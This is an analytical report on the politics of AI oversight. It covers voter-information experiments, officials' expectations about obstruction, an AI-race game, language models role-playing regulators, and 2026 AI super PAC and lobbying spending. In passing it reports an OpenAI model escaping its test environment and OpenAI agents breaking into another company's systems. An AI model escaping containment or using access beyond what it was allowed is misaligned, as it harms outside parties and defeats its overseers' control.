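In the Metaketa project, separate research teams agreed to run similar field experiments and to publish the results whatever they were. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pools the six completed experiments, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. In the two months before an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters factual, non-partisan information about the incumbent by flyer, text message or video. Voters in Benin, for example, learned how active their legislator was in the National Assembly, and voters in Brazil learned whether an auditor had rejected the mayor's accounts.

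Five of the six teams first asked voters what they believed. News counted as good if it was better than a voter expected and bad if it was worse. Good news raised the incumbent's vote by 0.62 percentage points, and bad news raised it by 0.36 points. Neither figure differs statistically from zero, although the trials, with 24,007 observations, would probably have detected a change in the votes of 5 people in 100. Dunning and colleagues repeated the analysis in 18,886 ways, and fewer than 1% of the versions showed a significant effect of either kind of news on vote choice.

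In the earlier regulator example, a failure lowered belief from 0.50 to 0.25. The same drop would lose an incumbent 25 points of support if voters' thresholds were evenly spread. In the trials, the 95% confidence interval excludes a loss of more than 2.8 points after bad news. If the news had been as informative as the failure in the example, at most about one voter in nine could have reacted as Bayes' rule requires.

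News about a municipal budget may tell voters less than that. But a voter who follows Bayes' rule should react more to surprising news than to expected news, and Dunning and colleagues found no sign that voters did. The information also did not change what voters thought of the politicians' honesty or effort. In some of the studies, many voters seem not to have understood the information.

Some results from the same project suggest that voters do sometimes respond to such information, so an opposition party might still gain by sabotaging an AI testing office to deny the governor credit for its success. Three teams also gave the information in public, where voters knew that others had received it. In their pooled results, good news had a large effect, though one study accounts for most of it, and bad news had none. News of an AI office's success would also reach people publicly, through the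 media, and good news is what an open saboteur suppresses. In Mexico, official precinct returns showed that the information raised the incumbent's vote, perhaps because many voters had expected worse, but raised it less where it revealed more malfeasance.

Dunning and colleagues also saw signs that politicians tried to stop negative information from spreading, notably in Mexico and in India, where a seventh planned study never took place. Those politicians apparently expected voters to care. An opposition party also acts on what it expects voters to do, so it may sabotage a policy even if voters would hardly have noticed the policy's success.

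### What politicians expect to gain by obstructing

In *Partisan Obstruction in Antimajoritarian Institutions*, Broockman and Butler measured such expectations through experiments in a 2012 survey of American mayors and city councillors, about a fifth of whom replied. The questions were about local taxes, not AI.

In one experiment, about 290 officials read about a council whose majority party had once proposed changing the city's fuel tax. A new mayor from the other party then took up the same plan, which 65% of residents supported. Many councillors still thought the plan would benefit the city, but some worried that the mayor would get the credit. A randomly chosen half of the officials read that the council let the plan pass, and the rest read that the council blocked it.

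| How likely officials thought each outcome was | Council blocked the plan | Council let it pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor becomes more popular | 51.3% | 57.9% | −6.6 |
| Mayor wins re-election | 55.7% | 57.0% | −1.3 (not significant) |
| Councillors face a difficult primary | 51.2% | 44.6% | +6.6 |

The officials thought that obstruction would hurt the mayor's popularity, as the electoral theories require, but would have almost no effect on re-election. In the example from Hirsch and Kastellec's model, sabotage cut a trailing governor's chance of re-election from 60% to zero, because the voter had nothing else to judge the governor by. Officials who have run in real elections seem to think that a single policy matters far less. The wording may have affected the popularity result, since the survey appears to have asked one group about an increase in popularity and the other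 about a decrease.

The officials also expected primary voters to punish the obstructing councillors. That fits poorly with the theory that senators hold up bills to impress their party's core primary voters. But these councillors blocked a popular plan that had been their own, which would be hard to justify to any voter. A legislator who withheld resources from an AI testing office that party activists had always disliked would run less risk in a primary.

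### Party labels as evidence

The same survey tested whether officials judge a policy by who proposes it. Broockman and Butler asked 621 officials how likely a tax change was to be the right decision for a city. Some read that their own party proposed it and the other party opposed it, and the rest read the reverse. On average, officials gave the plan a 39% chance of being right if it came from their own party and a 26% chance if it came from the other. The 13-point gap is about as large as the effect of replacing the plan with its exact opposite.

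Changing the party label multiplied the officials' odds that the plan was right by about 1.8. In the earlier example, one success by the regulator should double a voter's odds that the regulator is capable. The officials therefore gave a party label nearly as much weight as a voter should give a successful safety test, even though the text described the plan clearly and listed arguments for and against it.

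Broockman and Butler defend this as a sensible way to save effort. A legislator who usually ends up agreeing with party colleagues can copy their position on minor bills and use the time for other work. Legislators would be tempted to do the same with a bill on AI evaluations, which few of them have the background to judge. An opponent could therefore badly damage such a bill just by getting the other party's name attached to it.

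Party labels may do more to turn people against a policy than to win them over. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments on a hypothetical American free trade agreement and randomly varied which parties were said to support it. Support fell significantly among people who read that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party backed it. The White House letter against the Republican bill in Utah similarly showed Republican legislators that their own party's leader opposed it.

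No published experiment appears to have attached party labels to AI oversight rules. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support from both parties in the early years, which they attribute partly to the lack of established party positions to follow. A survey and case studies cannot show how much a party label would change a legislator's mind. But the findings suggest that an experiment run now could give different results from one run in 2023, because national leaders have since taken sides.

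A registered online experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to finish collecting responses on 1 November 2026. Participants reflect on an aspect of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different social and economic issues. The experiment could show whether AI divides people along lines of identity, but not how a party's endorsement affects support for an audit law.

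### What people want from AI rules before anyone campaigns

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and Germany, to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, relied on government or the technology firms themselves, and worked at the national or international level. The researchers varied these features at random, which let them estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

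People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. They preferred government authority to self-regulation by only about 3 points overall. In Brazil people slightly preferred self-regulation, and for AI in the workplace there was no clear preference. Being on the left or right made no difference to the kind of rules people favoured.

An opponent of mandatory audits could exploit the difference between those two gaps. If the effects simply add up, a voluntary industry scheme described as putting safety first would be more popular than a government scheme described as putting innovation first. Voters who want safety may not notice, or mind, that a company's own promise has replaced an outside check. The proposals carried no party or company names, and nobody argued against them, so the results describe opinion before a campaign starts.

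Tests of campaign messages have the opposite weakness, since they measure persuasion but often lack a comparison group. The consultancy Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to record their reactions to messages about AI risk. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes. Without a control group, the tests can't show how far the story changed anyone's mind, or whether it would still work after an opponent replied.

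To learn whether people discount a message from an interested source, a researcher has to vary the source while keeping the message the same. An experiment could, for example, attribute the same audit result to a public agency, a paid auditor or the developer's main competitor. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* removed the names from quotations by prominent people with strong views on AI before showing them to voters. That is a fair way to compare arguments, but it hides what a sceptical voter would most want to know, such as whether a warning came from someone who sells the product. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the message instead, presenting AI's effects on the environment to 2,142 Americans as either positive or negative to see how the framing changed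 their beliefs and policy preferences.

The Metaketa trials, which were not about AI, offer a little evidence on whether a source's credibility matters. In an unplanned analysis, Dunning and colleagues found that the information did not have more effect on voters who thought its source credible. But the information had almost no effect on anyone, so a doubtful source could not have weakened that effect much.

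### Players in a simulated AI race

The race models assume that developers cut corners because their rivals might. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this on 338 people recruited online. Each played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever got further won a prize of 100 points.

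At the end of the game, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of this rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Under these rules, a player who makes the same choice in all nine rounds would earn the following on average.

| Maximum risk | Plays Safe, rival Safe | Plays Unsafe, rival Safe | Plays Safe, rival Unsafe | Plays Unsafe, rival Unsafe |
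|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who must stick to one choice does best by matching the rival's choice. Two careful players earn the most together, but a careful player facing a reckless one earns almost nothing.

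Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, although the higher risk cuts a lone Unsafe player's earnings in the table from 49 to 12. Their willingness to take risks, measured separately beforehand, did not predict how they played. Raising a penalty that is already heavy may therefore do little to change behaviour, at least among people who play a game like this once.

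The positive findings are weaker evidence because they come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after seeing these results. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This is equivalent to a chance of about 65% instead of 50%. The table shows why responding this way was reasonable in the two riskier versions. The study does not prove that one move caused the next, because each choice also depended on everything that had happened before.

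The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is more fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead taking more risks.

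The rules also meant that only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the higher payments for Unsafe development without any danger. A trailing AI company that releases an unsafe model can still face lawsuits and harm the public, so the experiment probably exaggerates how reckless such companies would be.

Each player could see the rival's past moves, risk and progress. This is better information than any evaluator now gives one developer about another, yet Unsafe choices were common even at the highest risk. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms may hold back if they can quickly see a rival break away. The experiment suggests that seeing a rival's moves is not enough when the game is short and the first careless move prompts another. Players could not agree on limits, and they could punish a rival only by racing too.

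The game had no auditor for either player to obstruct. A new version could easily add a neutral tester who announces which player took more risks, and let either player pay to silence the tester, openly in some games and secretly in others. If the inequality for rival developers is right, players whose record was worse than their rival's would pay most often, and fewer players would pay when a scandal also shrank the prize. Such a study would still depend on online volunteers playing for small sums, and 44% of the volunteers in the existing game were South African. People who run AI companies, by contrast, answer to investors and know that they will meet the same competitors and regulators again.

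### Language models in place of people

Executives and regulators are hard to recruit for experiments, so some researchers ask AI models to play them. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had copies of one language model act as a developer, a regulator and a user. The payoffs match those in the simulations by Alalawi and colleagues. As in those simulations, the user in some games could choose to trust AI only when the regulator had a good reputation.

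In theory, this conditional trust should help when enforcement takes few resources. In a single round with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, playing the user, developer and regulator, it did increase trust and compliance. When Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral, played all three, the same change led the user to refuse AI, the developer to break the rules and the regulator to stop enforcing them. Over ten repeated rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first and then less and less, while Mistral Large's cooperated less at first and then recovered.

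A researcher who had used only one of the two models would have drawn a confident conclusion about whether regulators' reputations matter, but that conclusion would have depended on the model used. Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a model to choosing a population for an experiment on humans. This comparison overstates what the models can show, because we can at least learn something about Brazilians from a sample of Brazilians, whereas nobody knows which people, if any, GPT-4o's answers resemble.

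Newer models differ from one another even more. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 invented dilemmas based on known AI risks, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons when a rival country might not. In 39% of cases, the models did not choose the action that was best for everyone. In dilemmas where each side gains by breaking a deal whatever the other does, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. A forecast of whether rival developers would honour a common safety rule could therefore range from almost always to almost never, depending on which model stood in for them.

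Such studies provide evidence about the models themselves, which would matter if an agency or a company asked a model whether to trust a competitor. They can also help researchers find mistakes in an experiment's instructions before paying people to take part. They are not evidence that a governor, an auditor or a chief executive would obstruct oversight.

### How large an experiment on buyers would have to be

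None of these experiments showed a safety rating, certificate or incident report to someone choosing an AI product. Voters' behaviour is a poor guide to how buyers would behave, because the Metaketa voters had little reason to study a flyer when one vote almost never decides an election, whereas a hospital that buys an unsafe model bears the consequences.

The response curves from the earlier examples show how many people such a study would need. Suppose one group of customers learns the result of a developer's audit and another learns that a rival openly sabotaged it. If most customers are demanding, on average 29% of the first group and 25% of the second would buy. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 1,780 people in each group. If most customers are easily persuaded, the difference is smaller and each group needs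 about 11,000. A study with a few hundred participants would probably miss the difference, and researchers might wrongly conclude that sabotaging audits has no effect on sales.

It is much easier to test whether customers excuse a developer whose audit a rival sabotaged. An experiment could compare people who read that the developer failed its audit with people who read that a rival sabotaged the audit. Among demanding customers, Bayes' rule and the squared curve predict that 6% of the first group and 25% of the second would buy. About 55 people in each group would be enough to detect this difference. If both groups bought equally rarely, customers would be punishing the developer for its rival's sabotage.

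Testing whether buyers discount a source with a stake in the outcome takes even more people. In the earlier example of an auditor whose verdict the developer dictates a quarter of the time, a pass should raise belief to 0.61 instead of 0.67. If the response curve is a straight line, a researcher would need about 1,000 people in each group to tell sensible discounting from none.

Researchers can recruit many consumers online, but far fewer people who buy AI systems for hospitals, banks or government departments. Professional buyers may be easier to study in one respect, though. They often choose a single supplier, and if most of them require slightly more confidence than they have in an untested developer, a missing audit result would change many of their decisions. In the extreme case where they all share a threshold of 0.6, open sabotage cuts the share who buy from 60% to zero, and a researcher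 would detect the drop with fewer than ten buyers in each group.

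## Lobbying and election spending in the United States, 2025–2026

The 2026 elections to the US Congress give some evidence of who would pay to weaken AI oversight, which experiments cannot show. Executives and investors in the AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Buying advertisements against a politician who favours reporting duties is lawful opposition, but it starts to become obstruction when the aim is to frighten other politicians out of proposing such duties.

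### The two networks and their money

The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national law. Its largest donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI. A few months later, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the biggest donor to its non-profit arm, Public First Action. Each network runs one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

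Published totals for these groups differ by tens of millions of dollars, partly because some include promised money and others only money received. In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The donations on record are smaller. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) lists $50 million from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. In December 2025, Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* credited Brockman with $50 million, but the couple later backed out of the second half. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the elections and had just over $20 million left. Together these sums come close to the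 $75 million from these donors.

Public First Action had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), so it is inaccurate to say the company paid for campaign advertisements. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other work frees more of its remaining money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own.

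Public First said it spent more than $63 million on the elections, according to a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV Profit. Leading the Future's $54 million brings the two networks' total to more than $117 million. But *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) gives only $79 million for all AI super PACs together, citing Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The tracker's figure covers House and Senate races, while the networks' totals probably also include state races and advertising by affiliated non-profits.

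Meta concentrated on state politics and planned to put $45 million into a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into another in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. The larger committee aims partly to counter state regulation of AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Guardrails Alliance, whose funders include teachers' unions, launched in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future.

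### A national framework or a patchwork of state rules

Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, told Reuters that the group seeks "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". It opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and it argues that a different law in every state would hold back American companies and help China. This argument has some force, since the states already differ on reporting deadlines and audits. But New York copied most of California's law, so state laws vary less so far than the group's advertisements suggest.

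Public First and its allies say that in the United States only the states have binding rules for frontier models, and that a national law should not override those rules unless it replaces them with adequate safeguards. Amodei has called federal preemption of state laws "too blunt". They also accuse Leading the Future of intimidation. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to scare lawmakers away from AI safety altogether.

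Both sides could in principle support a federal law with strong duties, so they disagree mainly about what should happen before Congress passes one. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reported in June that federal legislation had stalled. Until Congress passes a law, preempting state laws would leave almost no binding rules.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on safety plans and incident reports. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed retiring congressman Jerry Nadler in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the party's primary would in effect choose the winner. A month later, when the legislature had passed the RAISE Act but Governor Hochul had not yet signed it, Leading the Future promised to stop him. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super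 PACs lose their fear factor*, the group was retaliating for his work on the bill, and it promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians elsewhere who threatened American leadership in AI.

The group's first television advertisement, in December, attacked the bill, claiming that Bores would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats" who would crush innovation and cost New York jobs. By February the group had moved to a subject that Democratic voters cared about more. Its mailings and text messages criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that had contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out President Trump's deportations. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of that work, and that one of its founders was a donor to Leading the Future. Some voters may have turned against Bores over Palantir's work for ICE without having any view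 on AI reporting duties.

| Who spent | For or against | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.1 million |
| Public First | For Bores | $12 million to $15 million |
| All super PACs favouring stricter AI rules, including Public First | For Bores | More than $18 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher, another candidate | $10 million |

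Estimates of Public First's spending vary with the date and the method. Politico reported $12 million in the week of the vote, and Stan reported about $15 million in November. Sledge found in federal records that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which implies about $13 million from Public First. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* puts all super PAC spending on the race at $27 million. The AI groups account for nearly all of that, so the total probably leaves out most of Bloomberg's money.

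Bores lost to Lasher, also a state assembly member, on 23 June 2026. When the Associated Press called the race, Lasher had 39% of the vote, Bores had 35% and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, had 10%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued the day before the vote that the attack had raised his support. The events fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that $18 million of friendly advertising made an obscure candidate well known. Lasher also had strengths unconnected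 with AI, including endorsements from Nadler and Hochul and money from Bloomberg, and much of the campaign concerned Israel. Nobody can tell from one race how many votes the attack won or lost.

The attack did not change the policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on new data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Lasher might harm the industry more than Bores would, and that Leading the Future should perhaps have backed Bores.

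### Whether the attack frightened other legislators

Molly White told WUWM that the networks cared less about one junior member of Congress than about sending a message to other candidates. The cryptocurrency industry had shown how this could work in 2024, when its super PAC, Fairshake, spent $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a senator sceptical of cryptocurrency. The two groups share a strategist, Josh Vlasto. In February 2026 Doug Calidas, who handles government affairs for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, said members of both parties were scared that the AI industry would do the same.

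By the summer, the threat looked weaker. Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. Brockman dropped his second $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and the group's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from it. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for the wider AI safety lobby. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed that claim as spin.

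The amounts spent may matter more than either man's verdict. Leading the Future's spending against Bores drew more than twice as much in his favour. A legislator who expected the same response would have little to fear from sponsoring an AI bill, at least while Public First's donors remained willing to pay. That protection would be less reliable in state legislative races, which a much smaller sum could decide before anyone outside noticed.

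Other sponsors of AI laws did well in 2026. Scott Wiener, who sponsored California's law, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored one in Colorado, both won seats in the US House. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah transparency bill the White House had opposed, won his election to the state Senate after openly criticising AI super PACs. These results show that sponsoring an AI law need not end a career. They don't show how many legislators were too frightened to propose one, and nobody appears to have counted.

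### What the November results can show

In November voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed and 10 of the 17 that Public First backed, according to NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races, including the Mississippi Senate contest, were still uncalled at the time, so its final success rate is between 85% and 90%, compared with 59% for Public First.

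Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 98% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had an even chance, about 43 would have won on average without it. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy and argues that it buys or rewards loyalty while making a super PAC look powerful. Sledge reported five days before the vote that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42% of it on Bores's primary.

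Leading the Future's most expensive general-election campaign failed. One of its committees and another closely linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost with 46.5% of the vote. Some reports put the total at $4.1 million, and a lower figure of just over $2 million covers only the first committee. The seat probably looked safe when Leading the Future announced its support in September, because Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that the second committee started spending in the final weeks, when Graham was in trouble.

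Leading the Future spent more than $500,000 each to support Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Flint's race was undecided the morning after the election, but Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* lists both candidates among the losers. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Flint and a similar sum against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who also lost.

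White counted twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election. Cryptocurrency and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in nine of them. But more than $64 million of that, about six sevenths, was cryptocurrency money unrelated to AI, spent in Ohio, where Brown returned to the Senate.

A national swing to the Democrats makes even the AI results hard to interpret. Republicans lost Senate races in South Carolina, Texas, Kansas and Iowa, states they would normally expect to win. Public First spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who then lost to the sitting Democrat, and Stan reports that most Republicans backed by Public First or Leading the Future in the closest races lost. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, so the losses look more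 like a vote against the Republican Party.

Many voters never learned that the advertisements were connected to AI. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, presented him as a "Trump conservative" who would promote American technology investment, and did not mention AI. Its consultants had learned from the cryptocurrency campaign to talk about whatever would appeal to local voters. A win for such a candidate is therefore not evidence that voters approve of light regulation.

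The group probably bought only access, and even that was unreliable. It spent more than $2 million to support Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Still, blocking a law takes fewer allies than passing one. Hunt pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so about 40 senators could stop a bill.

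### What voters think of AI and of rules for it

In September 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development. In a Pew survey, 58% were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Pew also found that Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI.

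In NBC's exit poll for the 2026 election, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% said AI and data centres were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

None of these questions covered outside audits or incident reports. A voter who blames a data centre for higher electricity bills may have no opinion on who should test a model for dangerous capabilities. Lundgren and Tallberg found only a slight preference for government authority over self-regulation. A politician could therefore satisfy much of this public concern by opposing a data centre, without voting for audits.

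After the summer primaries, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The November results do not show otherwise, because Democrats who criticised the technology industry also benefited from the national swing.

### Is Anthropic's spending a bid for advantage?

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging the industry. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Anthropic said it made its donations because it did not want to "sit on the sideline" while politicians wrote the rules. The company said it wanted flexible regulation and "real transparency" from the companies that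 build the most powerful models.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture would be right only if the rules helped Anthropic more than its competitors. But the California and New York laws bind OpenAI, Google and Meta as much as Anthropic, and spare most start-ups the heaviest duties. Anthropic could still gain if public tests showed that its models were safer, but that advantage would depend on the tests being honest and would be hard to call capture.

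The donations do not prove that Anthropic is sincere either, because a careless company of its size could afford $40 million just as easily. That sum is about 0.004% of Anthropic's valuation, which is close to $1 trillion. Anthropic's support for particular duties, especially ones that would slow its own releases, would be better evidence.

Critics make a similar complaint about OpenAI. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff in February that OpenAI would not fund super PACs, because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. By then its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to the super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI says that Brockman gave in a personal capacity, and Brockman says that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of giving "lip service" to regulation while funding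 a group that attacks its supporters. Politico reported that by June OpenAI supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. A company can consistently support those reviews and oppose separate state laws, though supporting federal reviews would also be convenient while Congress was doing little.

The Campaign Legal Center, a non-partisan group that wants stricter campaign finance rules, objects to both camps. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it estimates that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the elections, and argues that they are drowning out everyone else who will have to live with the results. On this view, Public First's methods can do harm even though it supports oversight, because companies that pay for the debate also decide which kinds of oversight get discussed.

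### Lobbying in Washington

Companies also lobby officials directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a record $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That was 61% more than in the same months of 2025. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the companies' own filings total only $5.79 million, with $2.15 million from Nvidia, $2.11 million from Anthropic and $1.53 million from OpenAI. It attributes the gap to accounting, as Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. The figures are therefore not exactly comparable.

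Anthropic reported in its filings that it spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, up from $3.1 million in all of 2025 (Quartz, 2026). Many organisations besides the AI developers also lobby on AI. In 2025 lobbyists represented 774 organisations on the issue, more than five times as many as in 2020, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*.

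More than a third of the $5.79 million in the POGO figures came from Anthropic, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, oversimplified when he responded that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Lobbying totals cannot show which side a company took, because the reports list the subjects discussed but not what the lobbyists asked for. The subjects in OpenAI's reports included cybersecurity evaluations for its most advanced models, oversight frameworks, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection would let developers warn one another about dangerous behaviour, but it could also make it easier for them to agree on terms that suited them all.

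### How the record fits the electoral predictions

In Hirsch and Kastellec's model of sabotage, an uninformed opposition does not sabotage a politician who is far behind. If Calvin is right about the early polls, Bores was far behind when Leading the Future chose him as a target. The RAISE Act had not taken effect, so there was no visible success to prevent. A desire to hide good news therefore cannot explain the attack, but a desire to deter other legislators can. A group with that aim would even prefer a weak target, because an easy victory makes a better warning.

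The attack may also have improved Bores's reputation, as sabotage by an informed opponent can in the same model. Bores said in February that the industry's openness about its reasons had been "nothing but a benefit so far". But the saboteur in the model accepts the boost to its target's reputation in order to prevent a policy success. Leading the Future had no such success to prevent and probably misjudged the voters.

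Gieczewski and Li predict that opponents will fight very popular measures hardest before they become law and leave them alone afterwards. AI safety rules are very popular if Gallup's 80% is a fair guide, and the campaign against Bores began before Hochul signed his bill. There is no sign that either network has tried to disable New York's new oversight office. The office has been slow to get staff, but this happened under the same governor who signed the law. This evidence only weakly supports the prediction, because the law is not yet in force and opponents have had little to sabotage.

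The timing of the election spending cannot serve as a test, because campaign advertising always comes before a vote. The networks spent most heavily on the primaries and pulled back before November, which makes sense if they wanted to influence who would hold safe seats and had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

Lobbying offers a better test, because companies can do it at any time. Lobbying spending reached a record in the quarter before the election, but that quarter also included the White House Accord and OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into another company's systems, so companies had reasons to lobby that were unrelated to the election. The reports for October to December, due in January 2027, will help to separate these explanations. If the electoral calendar drives the spending, it should fall after November. If companies are lobbying over a federal law that would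 displace state rules, spending should hold steady or rise as the new Congress prepares to meet.

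## How governments and parties have treated AI evaluators and reporting rules

Election spending can influence the people who write AI rules, but a government can act on the rules directly. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has repealed a reporting duty, stopped its own evaluators from publishing, and taken a state to court over its AI laws. Such acts may come from a wish to see oversight fail, a sincere belief that it does more harm than good, or a quarrel between departments. The administration has also endorsed outside audits.

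### The repeal of the federal reporting duty

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it never finalized it.

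Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to find and undo measures taken under it that hindered American leadership in AI. Frontier developers then had no general duty under American law to report on their models' dangers until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

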